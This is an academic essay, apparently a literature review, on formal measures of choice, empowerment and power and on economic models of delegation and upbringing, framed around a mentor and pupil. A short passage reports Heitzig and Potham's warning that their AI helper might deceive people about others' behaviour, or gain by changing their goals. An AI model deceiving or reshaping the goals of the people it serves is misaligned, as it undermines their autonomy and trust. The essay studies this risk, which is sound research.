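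It is also hard to infer a mentor's beliefs from the menus he prefers. Sadowski, in *Contingent Preference for Flexibility*, points out that standard models of this kind can't separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about which taste she will have. Suppose there is a one-quarter chance that she will like medicine, which would then be worth 20, and a three-quarters chance that she will like music, which would then be worth 6⅔. Every menu has the same expected value as in the table, so a mentor who thinks a taste for medicine is unlikely but very important ranks the menus exactly as one who thinks the two tastes are equally likely and equally important. Sadowski lets the ranking of menus depend on observable events, which in this example might include exam results. If those events matter enough to the choice, the ranking determines the beliefs.

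Even with the beliefs settled, the tastes are just a list of possibilities. A pupil gets 10 for the full menu whether their taste comes from trying both careers and thinking hard about them or settles by accident.

### Counting options

Someone who thinks that freedom has a value of its own may not want to measure it by anyone's tastes. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, ranked menus by freedom alone, using three axioms:

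- Indifference between no-choice situations: any two menus with a single option offer the same freedom.
- Simple monotonicity: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it from both, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

In "On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (1990), Pattanaik and Xu ranked menus of options by how much freedom of choice they offer. They set three conditions. First, all menus with only one option offer equal freedom. Second, adding another option to a one-option menu increases freedom. Third, adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change how they rank against each other. They proved that only one transitive ranking satisfies all three conditions. In that ranking, a menu with more options always offers more freedom, and menus of the same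 size offer equal freedom.

An example with four careers shows why. Medicine alone and carpentry alone rank equally because neither offers a choice. By independence, adding music to both keeps them equal, so {medicine, music} equals {carpentry, music}. Music alone and the navy alone also rank equally, so adding carpentry to both makes {carpentry, music} equal to {carpentry, navy}. Therefore {medicine, music} equals {carpentry, navy}, and similar steps work for any two pairs. By monotonicity, {medicine, music} ranks above {medicine}. Adding carpentry to both shows that a menu of three ranks above a menu of two, and the same argument extends to menus of any finite size.

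Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, showed that the quality of the careers makes no difference as long as we keep the axiom about single options, even if we weaken the other two. If adding a second option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, the axioms allow just one other ranking, on which all menus are equal. If independence also has to hold only for adding options and not for removing them, the axioms allow rankings that count options up to some cap and ignore the rest.

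Amartya Sen thought the axiom that all one-option menus give equal freedom was absurd. He imagined going home from the office in two situations, one where he may only hop on one leg and one where he may only walk. The axiom implies that he is equally free in both, although he would obviously rather walk. The same problem arises when terrible options are added to a menu. Potoms and Lauwers describe adding being beheaded at dawn to a menu of twelve good options, and they quote Pattanaik and Xu conceding that this would not normally make anyone freer.

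Counting options also gives a choice of twenty medical schools a higher score than a choice of ten medical schools and nine conservatoires. Some economists have therefore tried to measure how different the options are, but this requires someone to judge, for example, how different training as a surgeon is from training as a cellist.

Counting options makes some sense for a mentor who has no idea what his pupil will want. Kenneth Arrow valued menus by their expected best item, much as in Kreps's model, and Foster notes that this can reduce to counting if every possible ordering of the options is equally likely. But a mentor usually knows something about what his pupil will want, and can be fairly sure, for example, that she won't want to be beheaded.

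### Options that a reasonable person might want

Another repair uses preferences again, but doesn't rely on the pupil's own. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) traces it to Jones and Sugden, who considered all the preferences that a reasonable person could have in someone's position. An option is significant in a menu if at least one of those preferences ranks it above everything else there. Pattanaik and Xu later analysed a ranking that counts only the options that come top for some reasonable preference. For a seventeen-year-old with good marks and a good ear for music, medicine and music both count, because a reasonable person in that position could prefer either one.

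Jones and Sugden found that the idea conflicts with the axiom about single options. It seems natural to require that adding a significant option increases freedom and that adding an insignificant one changes nothing. In Sen's journey home, if every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping, then walking is a significant addition to {hop}, and hopping is an insignificant addition to {walk}. So {hop, walk} offers more freedom than {hop} but the same freedom as {walk}. This means {walk} offers more freedom than {hop}, but under the axiom the two are equal. Pattanaik and Xu later kept the axiom and dropped the requirement that adding a significant option always increases freedom, so their count gives both {hop, walk} and {hop} a score of 1.

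The effect of brainwashing on the pupil's score depends on whose preferences the modeller uses. Foster considers the preferences that a person might turn out to have, which is close to Kreps's approach. Brainwashing reduces these to one, so the medicine-only menu then offers as much freedom as the full menu. Jones and Sugden's reasonable preferences need not include the person's own, so her score stays the same whatever her mentor makes her want. Under their measure, he neither gains nor loses by brainwashing her. The score also depends on who draws up the list of reasonable preferences, which Jones and Sugden take as given. A mentor who loves medicine might leave out a preference for music.

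Foster says his measures cover only part of freedom. Following Sen, he distinguishes the process by which someone chooses from the opportunities she has, and he measures the opportunities. His example is Jill, a graduate who becomes a teacher. Society might have removed civil engineering, which she preferred, from her options because it thought the job unsuitable for women. A village chieftain might have pressured her to follow his preferences, or an official might have made the choice for her. Removing engineering leaves Jill with fewer options, so counting them would reveal the loss, but pressure on her preferences may leave the number of options unchanged.

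A menu also doesn't show why an option is missing. Barberà and colleagues compare a man who cannot play football because the state bars black players with one who cannot because of a physical disability. They point out that the first man may have lost more freedom, even though the same option is missing from both menus.

The literature on menus does contain one argument about how choice affects the chooser, which is that choosing develops a person's faculties. Barberà and colleagues trace this argument to John Stuart Mill. Sugden added that the choice has to be significant, since choosing between a good apple and a rotten one does little to develop anyone's faculties. He also saw that a new option can make a choice less demanding. A pupil torn between three careers has to think hard, but she no longer needs to if she gains a fourth option that is obviously better than the others.

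Within the work on menus, this argument comes closest to the enabling relation. A mentor who accepted it would sometimes want his pupil to face a harder choice instead of a longer menu. But to measure the mentor's success, a modeller would have to describe how choosing affects the pupil, because a menu contains only her options.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists have measured choice by how much difference an agent's actions make. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005 and called it empowerment. It relies on mutual information, which is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit settles a yes-or-no question with even odds. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, give the original definition of empowerment over n steps as

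maximum of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

where A₁ to Aₙ are the agent's actions, Oₙ is what it observes after the last of them, and I is the mutual information between the two. The maximum is over all the ways of assigning probabilities to sequences of actions.

If the pupil can apply for five careers and each application is certain to succeed, the maximum occurs when she is equally likely to apply for each. Her empowerment is then log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. A sixth career raises it to log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. Unlike a count of options, empowerment also depends on how reliably her actions work. With two careers, it is 1 bit if she always gets the one she applies for, 0.53 bits if she gets the other one a tenth of the time, and 0 if a coin toss decides which one she gets.

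This measure is attractive to engineers who train artificial assistants because they can calculate it without knowing her goals. But for the same reason, a sixth career adds 0.26 bits whether she would love or hate it.

A pupil with six careers open to her still scores 2.58 bits even if brainwashing has made it certain that she will apply for medicine. The measure counts everything she could do, however unlikely she is to do it. Capdepuy, who later generalized the measure, wrote that "the actual controller of the agent is not considered."

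A modeller could calculate the score from the pupil's actual behaviour instead of taking the maximum. The brainwashed pupil would then score 0, because an action that was never in doubt carries no information. But a pupil who had tried all six careers and firmly settled on medicine would also score 0, while one who picked an application form at random would score the full 2.58 bits. A mentor who maximized this score would do best to keep his pupil undecided until she applied.

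### Plasticity and the pupil who has to be teachable

Forming goals also requires being open to experience. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. At each step, they measure how much the observations so far help to predict the next action, beyond what could be predicted from the earlier history, then add up these amounts. An agent that follows a fixed plan whatever happens has zero plasticity. If no experience could turn the brainwashed pupil away from medicine, her choice of career has no plasticity, so this measure can detect a closed mind, which empowerment can't.

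When two agents interact only with each other, one agent's empowerment equals the other's plasticity. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob play poker, and each player observes the other's actions. The information that flows from Alice's actions to Bob's is both her empowerment and his plasticity. Likewise, a pupil's plasticity equals her mentor's empowerment, so a more teachable pupil gives her mentor more influence, which he can use to teach or control her.

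Plasticity does not distinguish between these uses. Suppose the mentor tosses a coin to decide whether to order her into medicine or music, and she always obeys. Now suppose he instead tosses the coin to decide whether she spends a week on a hospital ward or with an orchestra, and she finds good reasons to apply for whichever career she has just seen. In both cases, one bit flows from him to her.

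Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's own empowerment and plasticity can be in tension. One of their examples is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. In the room at one end, the light turns on and off at random and the switch does nothing, so the mouse can learn from the light but cannot influence it. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing new by watching it. In the rooms in between, the mouse has some control over the light and can learn something from it.

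Suppose a mentor and a pupil each send the other ten yes-or-no signals. The information that flows from mentor to pupil and the information that flows from pupil to mentor add up to the mutual information between the two sequences of signals, which can't exceed 10 bits. If 7 bits flow from mentor to pupil, at most 3 can flow the other way. If all 10 flow from mentor to pupil, the pupil's signals have no influence on the mentor's.

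A person can still be both very teachable and very self-directing under this theorem, which applies only when the modeller measures both quantities over the same intervals. Abel and colleagues note that an agent could alternate between phases of high plasticity and phases of high empowerment. For example, a pupil could spend the spring trying out careers and listening to advice, then make her own decision in September. The limit is also higher when people exchange more signals, and two people who are well below it can both become more responsive to each other.

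Empowerment measures an agent's influence on what it later observes, which is different from self-direction. A pupil can have plenty of influence while pursuing goals that someone else gave her, and she can direct her own life without having much effect on her mentor.

Abel and colleagues suggest a variation that would measure how much an agent's observations influence its policy instead of its actions. This comes closer to goal formation. For the pupil, it could capture a change in how she approaches choices in general. But it would measure only how much she changed, so a hypnotist and a good teacher could get the same score.

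### Power to achieve many possible goals

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) defines a measure of power that starts from goals instead of information and is intended as an objective for AI systems. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) revises the measure and justifies it more thoroughly from axioms.

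Heitzig and Potham's helper has a model of how the world works and of how the person would behave under each of many possible goals. Unlike the helper in an assistance game, it does not try to infer what the person wants, because Heitzig and Potham think that people's goals change and that nobody can reliably identify them.

A goal here is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the pupil plays in an orchestra. Her capability C for a goal is 1 if she has achieved it and 0 if it is out of reach. Otherwise, C is her expected capability one step later if she pursues the goal, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. So C is roughly the probability that she would succeed, reduced for delay. The calculation uses her likely behaviour in pursuing the goal, including her habits and mistakes.

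Her individual power combines her capabilities for all the possible goals:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

If a person can achieve any one of k goals for certain, and no others, her power is log₂ k bits. In this simple case, her power equals her empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from properties that they think a measure of power should have:

- Greater capability for any goal increases power. Goals that are out of reach make no difference, and goals for which she is equally capable in two situations do not affect which situation gives her more power. Together with some technical conditions, this means that the formula must add up a separate term for each goal.
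- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as C rises.
- An equal delay to every goal does not change which of two situations gives her more power. This makes each term a power of C, with an exponent above 1.
- If two parts of her life have nothing to do with each other, her power over both together is the sum of her power over each. This requires the logarithm.

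The exponent is 2 partly because this makes the scale symmetrical. With k possible outcomes, a person's power is log₂ k if she can bring about whichever she likes, and −log₂ k if all are equally likely whatever she does.

The preference for more attainable goals could lead a helper away from enabling someone to set her own goals. Suppose the pupil will end up in either medicine or music, and her chance of success is 90% if she aims for medicine and 60% if she aims for music. Ignoring delay, her power is log₂(0.81 + 0.36) = 0.23 bits. If her mentor moved some of her coaching from music to medicine, the chances could become 100% and 50%, and her power would rise to log₂(1 + 0.25) = 0.32 bits. A mentor who maximized the lesser of the two chances would instead move coaching from medicine to music. Heitzig and Potham adopt the preference because someone who can choose between two certain outcomes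 seems more powerful than someone who can choose between two coin tosses. That reason is plausible, but the preference also gives a helper a reason to strengthen whichever goal is already easier to attain.

### More people and imperfect choices

For several people, Heitzig and Potham define total power as

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

where I₁ is the first person's power, I₂ is the second person's, and so on. A higher value of ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ = 1 and two pupils each have two certain options, no gain for one can make up for cutting the other to a single option. Protecting a pupil against gains for five others takes a ξ of at least log₂ 6, or about 2.58. A helper with that setting would refuse to take away one pupil's only choice in order to give five others more, and it would still be maximizing a single objective.

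The full objective also covers power over time and under uncertainty, and gives a higher score to steady, predictable power. The helper is more likely to take higher-scoring actions, but does not always take the highest-scoring one. Heitzig and Potham expect the formula to miss some important aspects of power, which could suffer if the helper maximized the score without restraint.

Because the formula uses a person's likely behaviour, giving her more options can reduce her power. Suppose the pupil sometimes picks the wrong career, but is about 7.4 times as likely to pick the one she is aiming for as any particular alternative. Her power is highest, at 1.09 bits, when she has six careers to choose from. With fifty, she makes so many mistakes that it falls to −0.22 bits. Empowerment doesn't depend on how often she makes mistakes, so it rises from 2.58 bits with six careers to 5.64 bits with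 fifty.

The helper can also increase a person's power by improving her judgment. If training makes her about 20 times as likely to pick the career she is aiming for as any particular alternative, her power with six careers rises from 1.09 to 1.94 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect their helper to teach people useful skills and give them information, although they base this on intuition and have not proved it.

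The analysis does cover how often the helper would check an order before carrying it out. In one example, a person makes a mistake a tenth of the time, and the helper asks for confirmation once. Asking more often would take longer and give her more chances to fail to confirm an order she meant to give. A mentor might also ask "Are you sure?" to catch a mistake.

This goes well beyond counting options, but it concerns her skill at pursuing a goal she already has. Each capability in the formula measures whether she could get something if she wanted it. A brainwashed pupil could still get into the conservatoire if she wanted to, so her power is unchanged. The helper therefore has no reason to brainwash her, which is an improvement on the mentor who used Kreps's expected values. But the helper would favour a method of study that raised her chances in every career, even if it also destroyed her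 interest in music.

The objective also does not rule out deception. Heitzig and Potham warn that their helper might give people false beliefs about one another's behaviour when accurate beliefs would make it harder for people to achieve their goals. This could happen when people would all do better by cooperating but don't expect the others to cooperate. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising any gap between people's beliefs about others' behaviour and the helper's own predictions.

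### Which goals to include

Heitzig and Potham require that every possible state of the world achieve at least one of the goals on the helper's list. Many lists meet this condition, and the choice of list affects the measure of a person's power. If the list contains just "medicine" and "music", and the pupil can achieve either for certain, closing the conservatoire reduces her power by one bit. If the list instead replaces "medicine" with forty medical specialities, all open to her, the closure reduces her power only from log₂ 41 to log₂ 40, or by 0.04 bits. The helper would then do very little to protect her chance of becoming a musician.

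They acknowledge this problem in an appendix and suggest treating each possible state as a separate goal, so that nobody has to write the list by hand. But the result then depends on how finely the helper's model divides the world into states. Heitzig and Potham had earlier rejected single states as goals, partly because using them causes problems when someone makes the model more detailed.

Heitzig and Potham also propose a compromise between their helper and one that learns a person's actual goals. The helper would form beliefs about what she wants and give more weight to the goals she is more likely to have. This would stop forty medical specialities from outweighing music by number alone, but it would bring back the difficulty with Kreps's model. Suppose medicine and music each have a weight of ½ and the pupil can achieve either for certain. The weighted sum is ½ + ½ = 1, which gives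 her 0 bits of power. If the conservatoire closes, the sum falls to ½ and her power falls to −1 bit. But if the helper first brainwashes her into wanting medicine, all the weight moves to medicine, so the sum stays at 1 and she loses no power when the conservatoire closes. The helper can therefore gain by changing her goals if the weights follow them, whereas fixed weights give her the same score however she came to have her goals.

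## Economic models of delegation and upbringing

Measures of choice give a helper something to maximize, but they don't explain why anyone with power over a decision would leave it to someone else. Economists' answer for firms is that a boss lets a subordinate decide when doing so benefits the boss. Economists have also modelled parents, who can influence what their children want as well as what they do.

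### Handing over a decision

Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, control over what actually happens. A principal who knows much less than her subordinate will usually approve whatever he proposes, so he has real authority without formal authority. The paper's examples include a company's board and its management, and a thesis advisor and a student.

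Suppose the mentor runs a music school, the pupil works for him, and one of them has to choose the programme for the summer concert. At first neither knows which programmes are good, and some are so bad that neither would pick one at random. Each can put effort into finding out, and will learn either how good every programme is or nothing. His favourite programme is worth 10 to him. Hers is worth 10a to him on average, where a is at most 1 and measures how well her favourite suits him.

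If he keeps the decision, he picks his own favourite whenever he is informed. If only she is informed, he approves her suggestion, because her favourite is better for him than no concert. When he is informed with probability E and she is informed with probability e, he expects

10E + (1 − E)·e·10a

If he gives her the decision, she picks her favourite whenever she is informed and takes his suggestion only when she isn't. He then expects

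e·10a + (1 − e)·10E

Let E be 0.5. Suppose she is informed with probability 0.4 if he can overrule her and 0.9 if he can't, because research is less worth doing when someone else may ignore it.

| Value of her favourite to him | He keeps the decision | He gives it to her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 (a = 0.7) | 5 + 0.5·0.4·7 = 6.4 | 0.9·7 + 0.1·5 = 6.8 |
| 5 (a = 0.5) | 5 + 0.5·0.4·5 = 6.0 | 0.9·5 + 0.1·5 = 5.0 |

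He should let her decide when a is above about 0.64. The whole gain comes from her extra effort. If she were informed with probability 0.4 whether or not he let her decide, letting her decide at a = 0.7 would bring him only 5.8.

These calculations hold his effort fixed. In the full model, he also does less research once she has the right to decide, because he has less use for what he learns. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss can even gain from being too busy to check on subordinates, because they take more initiative when they expect less interference.

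They also give a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on effort. Employers usually let employees choose their own hairstyles and private lives, because these matter a great deal to the employee and very little to the employer. In return for this freedom, an employee will accept lower pay or less say over something else.

Authority also affects what people tell each other. Suppose the pupil knows something that would make the mentor's research easier. If she has the authority to decide and telling him takes no effort, she gains by telling him, because his research can only help her. If he has the authority, she tells him only when his favourite option is worth enough to her. If she has a 0.4 chance of being informed herself, she keeps quiet when his favourite is worth less than 40% as much to her as her own. A mentor who wants a pupil to be frank with him therefore has some reason to give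 up the power to overrule her. This seems to apply to careers as well as concerts.

But the mentor in this model gives her freedom only as far as it serves him. If her tastes moved away from his and a fell from 0.7 to 0.5, he would take the decision back. Her tastes are also fixed in the model. Aghion and Tirole mention in a footnote that a principal might bring a subordinate's interests closer to his own through recruitment or training, but leave this out of the analysis.

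Adding it makes the model look much less like mentoring. At a = 0.5, the mentor keeps the decision and gets a payoff of 6.0. If he could first train her to share his tastes completely, so that a = 1, he could hand over the decision and get 9.5. He would accept a loss of up to 3.5 to do this. His best plan is to change what she wants and then give her complete freedom. Someone who looked only at who makes the decisions would mistake him for an enabling mentor.

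Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom*, point out that principals can sometimes "reprogram" the people who act for them. One of their examples is parents instilling goals in their children, which other economists have modelled directly.

### Parents who pass on their own tastes

Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, model how tastes spread from one generation to the next. A parent chooses how much effort to put into passing on her own tastes. If the effort fails, the child copies a random member of the population. The parent cares about how the child's life goes but judges it by her own tastes, an attitude Bisin and Verdier call "imperfect empathy".

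Suppose a mother values a life in medicine at 10 and a life in music at 4. If she passes on her taste, her daughter becomes a doctor. If the daughter instead acquires a taste for music and becomes a musician, the mother still values that life at 4, however happy her daughter is. Passing on her taste is therefore worth 6 to the mother, and she tries harder until the burden of extra effort outweighs the value of a better chance of success.

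How much a mother can gain by trying to pass on her taste depends on how many of her neighbours share it. Suppose her efforts succeed half the time. They raise the chance that her daughter will share her taste from 80% to 90% in a town where 80% of adults share it, and from 20% to 60% in a town where 20% do. Parents in a minority have more to gain and so try harder, which helps minority tastes persist. Bisin and Verdier identify conditions under which the population settles into a lasting mixture of tastes.

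*Cultural transmission, socialization and the population dynamics of multiple-trait distributions* (Bisin, Topa and Verdier, 2009) concludes that, with more than two tastes, the groups that last are mainly those that most dislike other groups' tastes. Parents who don't much mind what their children come to want have little reason to try to pass on their own tastes, so those tastes are more likely to die out. This is discouraging for enabling parents if their open-mindedness also has to be passed on.

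In a companion paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) compare imperfect empathy with perfect empathy, where the parent judges the child's life by the child's own tastes. They find that the kind of empathy strongly affects which preferences parents pass on. A perfectly empathic parent who can choose her child's tastes will choose the ones that are easiest to satisfy. She therefore still chooses for the child, although perfect empathy sounds closer to what the mentor has.

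### Parenting styles

Doepke and Zilibotti (2017), in *Parenting with Style*, combine the two kinds of empathy and let parents restrict children's options as well. The parent chooses the child's preferences and the set of options she will have, and the child then chooses from that set. The parent maximizes a sum of three things, minus the cost of the effort:

(1 − p)·(childhood as the child values it) + p·(childhood as the parent values it) + (the child's adult life as she will value it, discounted)

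The weight p measures how paternalistic the parent is. Doepke and Zilibotti use it to define parenting styles that the psychologist Diana Baumrind described in the 1960s. An authoritarian parent restricts the child's options for some purpose other than making her happy. An authoritative parent moulds the child's preferences, also for a purpose other than her happiness. A permissive parent makes an effort only for the child's own happiness. Doepke and Zilibotti add a neglecting parent, who does whatever takes the least effort.

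In the main application, children want to study less than their parents would like. A child who spends a fraction x of her time studying gives up that fraction of what she could consume now and multiplies her adult income by 1 + Rx. The parent can make the child feel guilty about consuming now, which lowers her enjoyment of it from 1.5 to as little as 1, the parent's own level.

Under Doepke and Zilibotti's illustrative settings, including p = 0.95, and with R set to 4, the child studies 42% of the time if left alone, while her parent would like 64%. Short of forcing her, the parent's best choice is to lower her enjoyment to about 1.08, after which she freely chooses to study 61% of the time. Her total utility, measured by the preferences she ends up with in each case, falls from about 4.9 to 4.3. Doepke and Zilibotti describe this as the loss from being "brain-washed with adult-like values".

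The parent could instead keep the child at home, dictate how much she studies and put her into the family trade. That trade pays insiders a premium, but there is a 50% chance that she has no talent for it. A child who leaves home always finds work that suits her talents, but her parent can no longer control how hard she studies. In the illustrative settings, where talent raises productivity by 50%, parents keep the child at home whenever the premium is above about 21%, whatever the return to studying.

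The model therefore predicts that parents will be authoritarian where children earn more by entering their parents' trade. Elsewhere, it predicts that parents will be permissive if the returns to education are low and authoritative if they are high, provided that the parents are paternalistic enough.

Doepke and Zilibotti compare these predictions with surveys in which people in rich countries named the qualities that children should learn at home. They classify parents who named obedience as authoritarian, any others who named hard work as authoritative, and any remaining parents who named independence or imagination as permissive. Across countries and survey waves, earnings inequality had a correlation of −0.63 with permissive parenting and 0.72 with authoritative parenting. Both correlations fit the theory, since unequal countries tend to reward education more. But countries differ in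 many other ways, and naming hard work is weak evidence that a parent is reshaping a child's preferences.

Independence is valuable in this model because it helps children find out what they are good at, which is also part of the purpose of a week on a ward or with an orchestra. But the parent always decides what the child enjoys. A parent with p = 0 leaves the child's enjoyment at 1.5 because that makes the child happiest. The model doesn't represent a child who works out for herself what to enjoy. The permissive parent respects inclinations that the child already has, but the pupil's inclinations don't settle the question.

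### Letting a child make mistakes

A parent can also help a child learn without changing her preferences. In *Parental Guidance and Supervised Learning* (Lizzeri and Siniscalchi, 2007), the parent and child both want the child's mistakes to be small over her whole life. The child repeatedly chooses how to do a task and learns from the results. The parent already knows the right way to do it and chooses how much to protect her from the consequences of her mistakes.

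Suppose the pupil thinks an audition needs 6 weeks of preparation, but it really needs 10. Her loss is the square of the gap between the weeks she prepares and the weeks the audition needs, so preparing for 6 weeks gives a loss of 16. Afterwards she revises her estimate to halfway between her old estimate and the time the audition turned out to need. Her mentor can secretly make the first audition easier or harder, but she will face a second one, which really needs 10 weeks, without him. Ignoring luck, four of his possible policies have the following results.

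| Policy | Weeks the first audition needs | Cost of first mistake | Her new estimate | Cost of second mistake | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letting go | 10 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Full sheltering | 6 | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Boot camp | 14 | 64 | 10 | 0 | 64 |
| 60% sheltering | 7.6 | 2.56 | 6.8 | 10.24 | 12.8 |

Full sheltering protects her from the consequences of her mistake now, but she learns nothing from it. What Lizzeri and Siniscalchi call boot camp exaggerates her mistake so that she learns the truth at once. They prove that the best policy is always strictly between no sheltering and full sheltering, and that parents should shelter less when a child has more of her life ahead of her. In the example, the best level of sheltering is 60% if there is one more audition. It falls to about 28% if there are ten more, all equally important, and she keeps learning from each.

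Lizzeri and Siniscalchi use the model to reinterpret twin studies. Twins raised apart turn out about as similar as twins raised together, which some researchers take as evidence that parents have little effect. The model can produce this pattern even though parents have large effects in it, partly because adoptive parents shelter children more on average than biological parents do.

This is a believable account of how good mentors let a pupil fail when failing is instructive and not too harmful. In the basic version, though, she doesn't realize that her mentor is influencing the results, and he can't tell her that auditions take 10 weeks. The main findings still hold when she takes his influence into account. The model is more seriously limited for the present question because the task has a right answer and the parent knows it. If there were a right career for the pupil and her mentor knew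 which, he could use this model to decide how quickly to let her discover it. A mentor who wants to enable her to set her own goals doesn't start with that answer, and there may not be one until she has made up her mind.

### A person who chooses her own preferences

In all these models of upbringing, a child's preferences come from her parents, from chance or from nature. But a utility-based model can include someone who chooses her own preferences, as the one in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) does.

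In their theory, people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A worldview is a utility function over actions, and a person can also hold a mixture of several. In each period she acts on her current worldview and chooses the one she will hold next. To compare the possibilities, she scores each future outcome as

(1 − λ)·(its value under the worldview she would then hold) + λ·(its value under her current worldview)

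The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A low λ means that she is willing to judge a future life by the standards she would have in it, which Bernheim and colleagues call mindset flexibility.

Suppose that these are the values of the two careers to the pupil under each worldview:

| | Medicine | Music |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor's worldview | 8 | 2 |
| Musician's worldview | 3 | 10 |

If she holds the doctor's worldview and keeps it, she expects 8 in every later period. If she adopts the musician's worldview and goes into music, she expects 10(1 − λ) + 2λ = 10 − 8λ. She therefore changes her worldview if λ is below 0.25 and keeps it if λ is above 0.25. If she holds the musician's worldview, she keeps it whatever λ is.

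An undecided pupil gives some weight to both worldviews. With λ = 0.5, she becomes a doctor if the doctor's worldview starts with more than about 69% of the weight, and a musician otherwise. From then on she holds a single worldview and acts on it. So by maximizing utility, she chooses which of her divided standards to live by and settles on an aim.

Bernheim and colleagues also prove that someone who naively expects each change of worldview to be her last will still eventually stop changing if she has finitely many actions to choose from. In another version of the model, people choose both their worldview and how flexible to be in future.

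This refutes the claim that utility theory can't represent choosing one's goals. The modeller still has to supply a list of worldviews, the value of each action under each worldview, and a rule for weighing the pupil's current worldview against the next one. She can't invent a worldview that isn't on the list, and she doesn't choose the rule. Her not choosing the rule is less serious than it may seem, because nobody chooses goals without already having some way to judge them, and the pupil has at least her upbringing and her sense of what bores her.

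The values are more troublesome, because the theory depends on comparing how good life is under one worldview with how good it is under another, and a person's choices within either worldview can't reveal that. In ordinary expected-utility theory, halving all of someone's scores changes nothing. Here, if the musician's scores were halved to 1.5 for medicine and 5 for music, a pupil who held that worldview would still make the same career choices, but a pupil with the doctor's worldview would never adopt it, however flexible she was.

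These comparisons also determine which worldview people end up with. Bernheim and colleagues prove that if one of two worldviews makes a person happier whatever she does, she will end up with that one for any λ between 0 and 1, although she may get there in stages. A pupil who chose her goals this way would drift towards whichever outlook was easiest to satisfy. Some people seem to lower their standards until they are content, so this may be a good prediction, but it is a poor guide for a mentor, who should worry if his pupil gave up both careers because she had learned to enjoy everything equally.

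The pupil also has to know what she would value under each worldview, which is hard at seventeen. Heifetz and Minelli study big decisions by people who can't foresee how their tastes will adapt. They call a decision self-justifying if the person doesn't regret it after her tastes have adjusted to it. This criterion requires much less foresight, but it often doesn't settle the choice. If medicine would make her glad to be a doctor and music would make her glad to be a musician, both careers are self-justifying. A career that a mentor brainwashes her into is also self-justifying if the brainwashing lasts. Whether her later approval should count at all is a philosophical question.

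### Autonomy in welfare economics

Economists judging whole economies face a similar difficulty, because they usually measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Their main result in favour of markets is the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics. Under strong assumptions, including that markets cover everything people care about, a competitive market reaches a Pareto efficient outcome, meaning that no change would benefit anyone without hurting someone else. The theorem takes preferences as given, but if a company can make people want its product, they may get what they want without being better off.

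Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, tries to add autonomy to the theorem because AI systems may come to shop on people's behalf or influence what people want. In Perrier's version, a person's welfare is a function W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her set of rights to make her own choices, and s describes institutions such as laws on manipulation and liability. Some of these rights have a price, and the law assigns or protects the others.

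The proof follows the classical one. Suppose some feasible alternative were better for one person and no worse for anyone else. Her bundle in that alternative must cost more than the one she bought, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's bundle must cost at least as much as the one they bought. The whole alternative would then be worth more at market prices than what the economy produced, but in equilibrium nothing feasible is worth more. In Perrier's version, the bundles include priced rights as well as goods, and the law keeps all other rights fixed.

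The result assumes that nobody can manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or "preference-formation process" unless prices or institutions account for the manipulation. If the assumption fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Perrier proposes taxing or regulating the influence, the usual remedy for side effects that markets ignore.

Setting such a tax requires knowing how much the influence changed the person's welfare W. The model takes W as given, but W is hard to specify for a pupil whose standards are still forming. Perrier's account of failures also covers any uncompensated and ungoverned action that changes how someone forms preferences, which includes both a manipulative advertisement and a free week with an orchestra. The model is meant to distinguish them by whether they raise or lower W, so a mentor cannot use it without first having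 a way to decide which influences are good for the pupil.

Perrier answers the argument that autonomy is just one more thing people value. Autonomy can enter the welfare function like anything else if preferences are stable, informed and free of manipulation. But autonomy is also a condition under which people form preferences, and including it in the welfare function doesn't ensure that the condition holds.

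Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, avoid the welfare function. They consider people whose preferences depend on context and propose a criterion of self-determination, on which a situation is better if people are aware of more of the contexts in which they could choose. Suppose the pupil prefers medicine after talking to her father and music after a concert. A mentor who points this out improves her situation by this criterion, whichever career she then picks, and one who keeps her away from concerts so that she never notices worsens it. This criterion is closer to the enabling relation than anything in the theory of delegation. However, it ranks situations only by awareness, and a pupil can be fully aware that her preferences vary and still not know what to do about it.

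### How much of the mentor these models represent

The economic models fit choices within a single setting well. Aghion and Tirole's model fits a mentor who steps back when doing so makes his pupil work harder, and Lizzeri and Siniscalchi's fits a mentor who lets his pupil fail an early audition. Both models would also fit some campaigning mentors.

These models also state aims precisely enough to apply to different pupils. A parent in Doepke and Zilibotti's model has the same objective whether the child lives on a farm or in a city, and the model predicts how the parent's behaviour will differ. But the aims are a good concert, a child who shares her parent's tastes, a happy and successful child, or a child who makes few mistakes. A parent can achieve any of these without the child forming any goals of her own.

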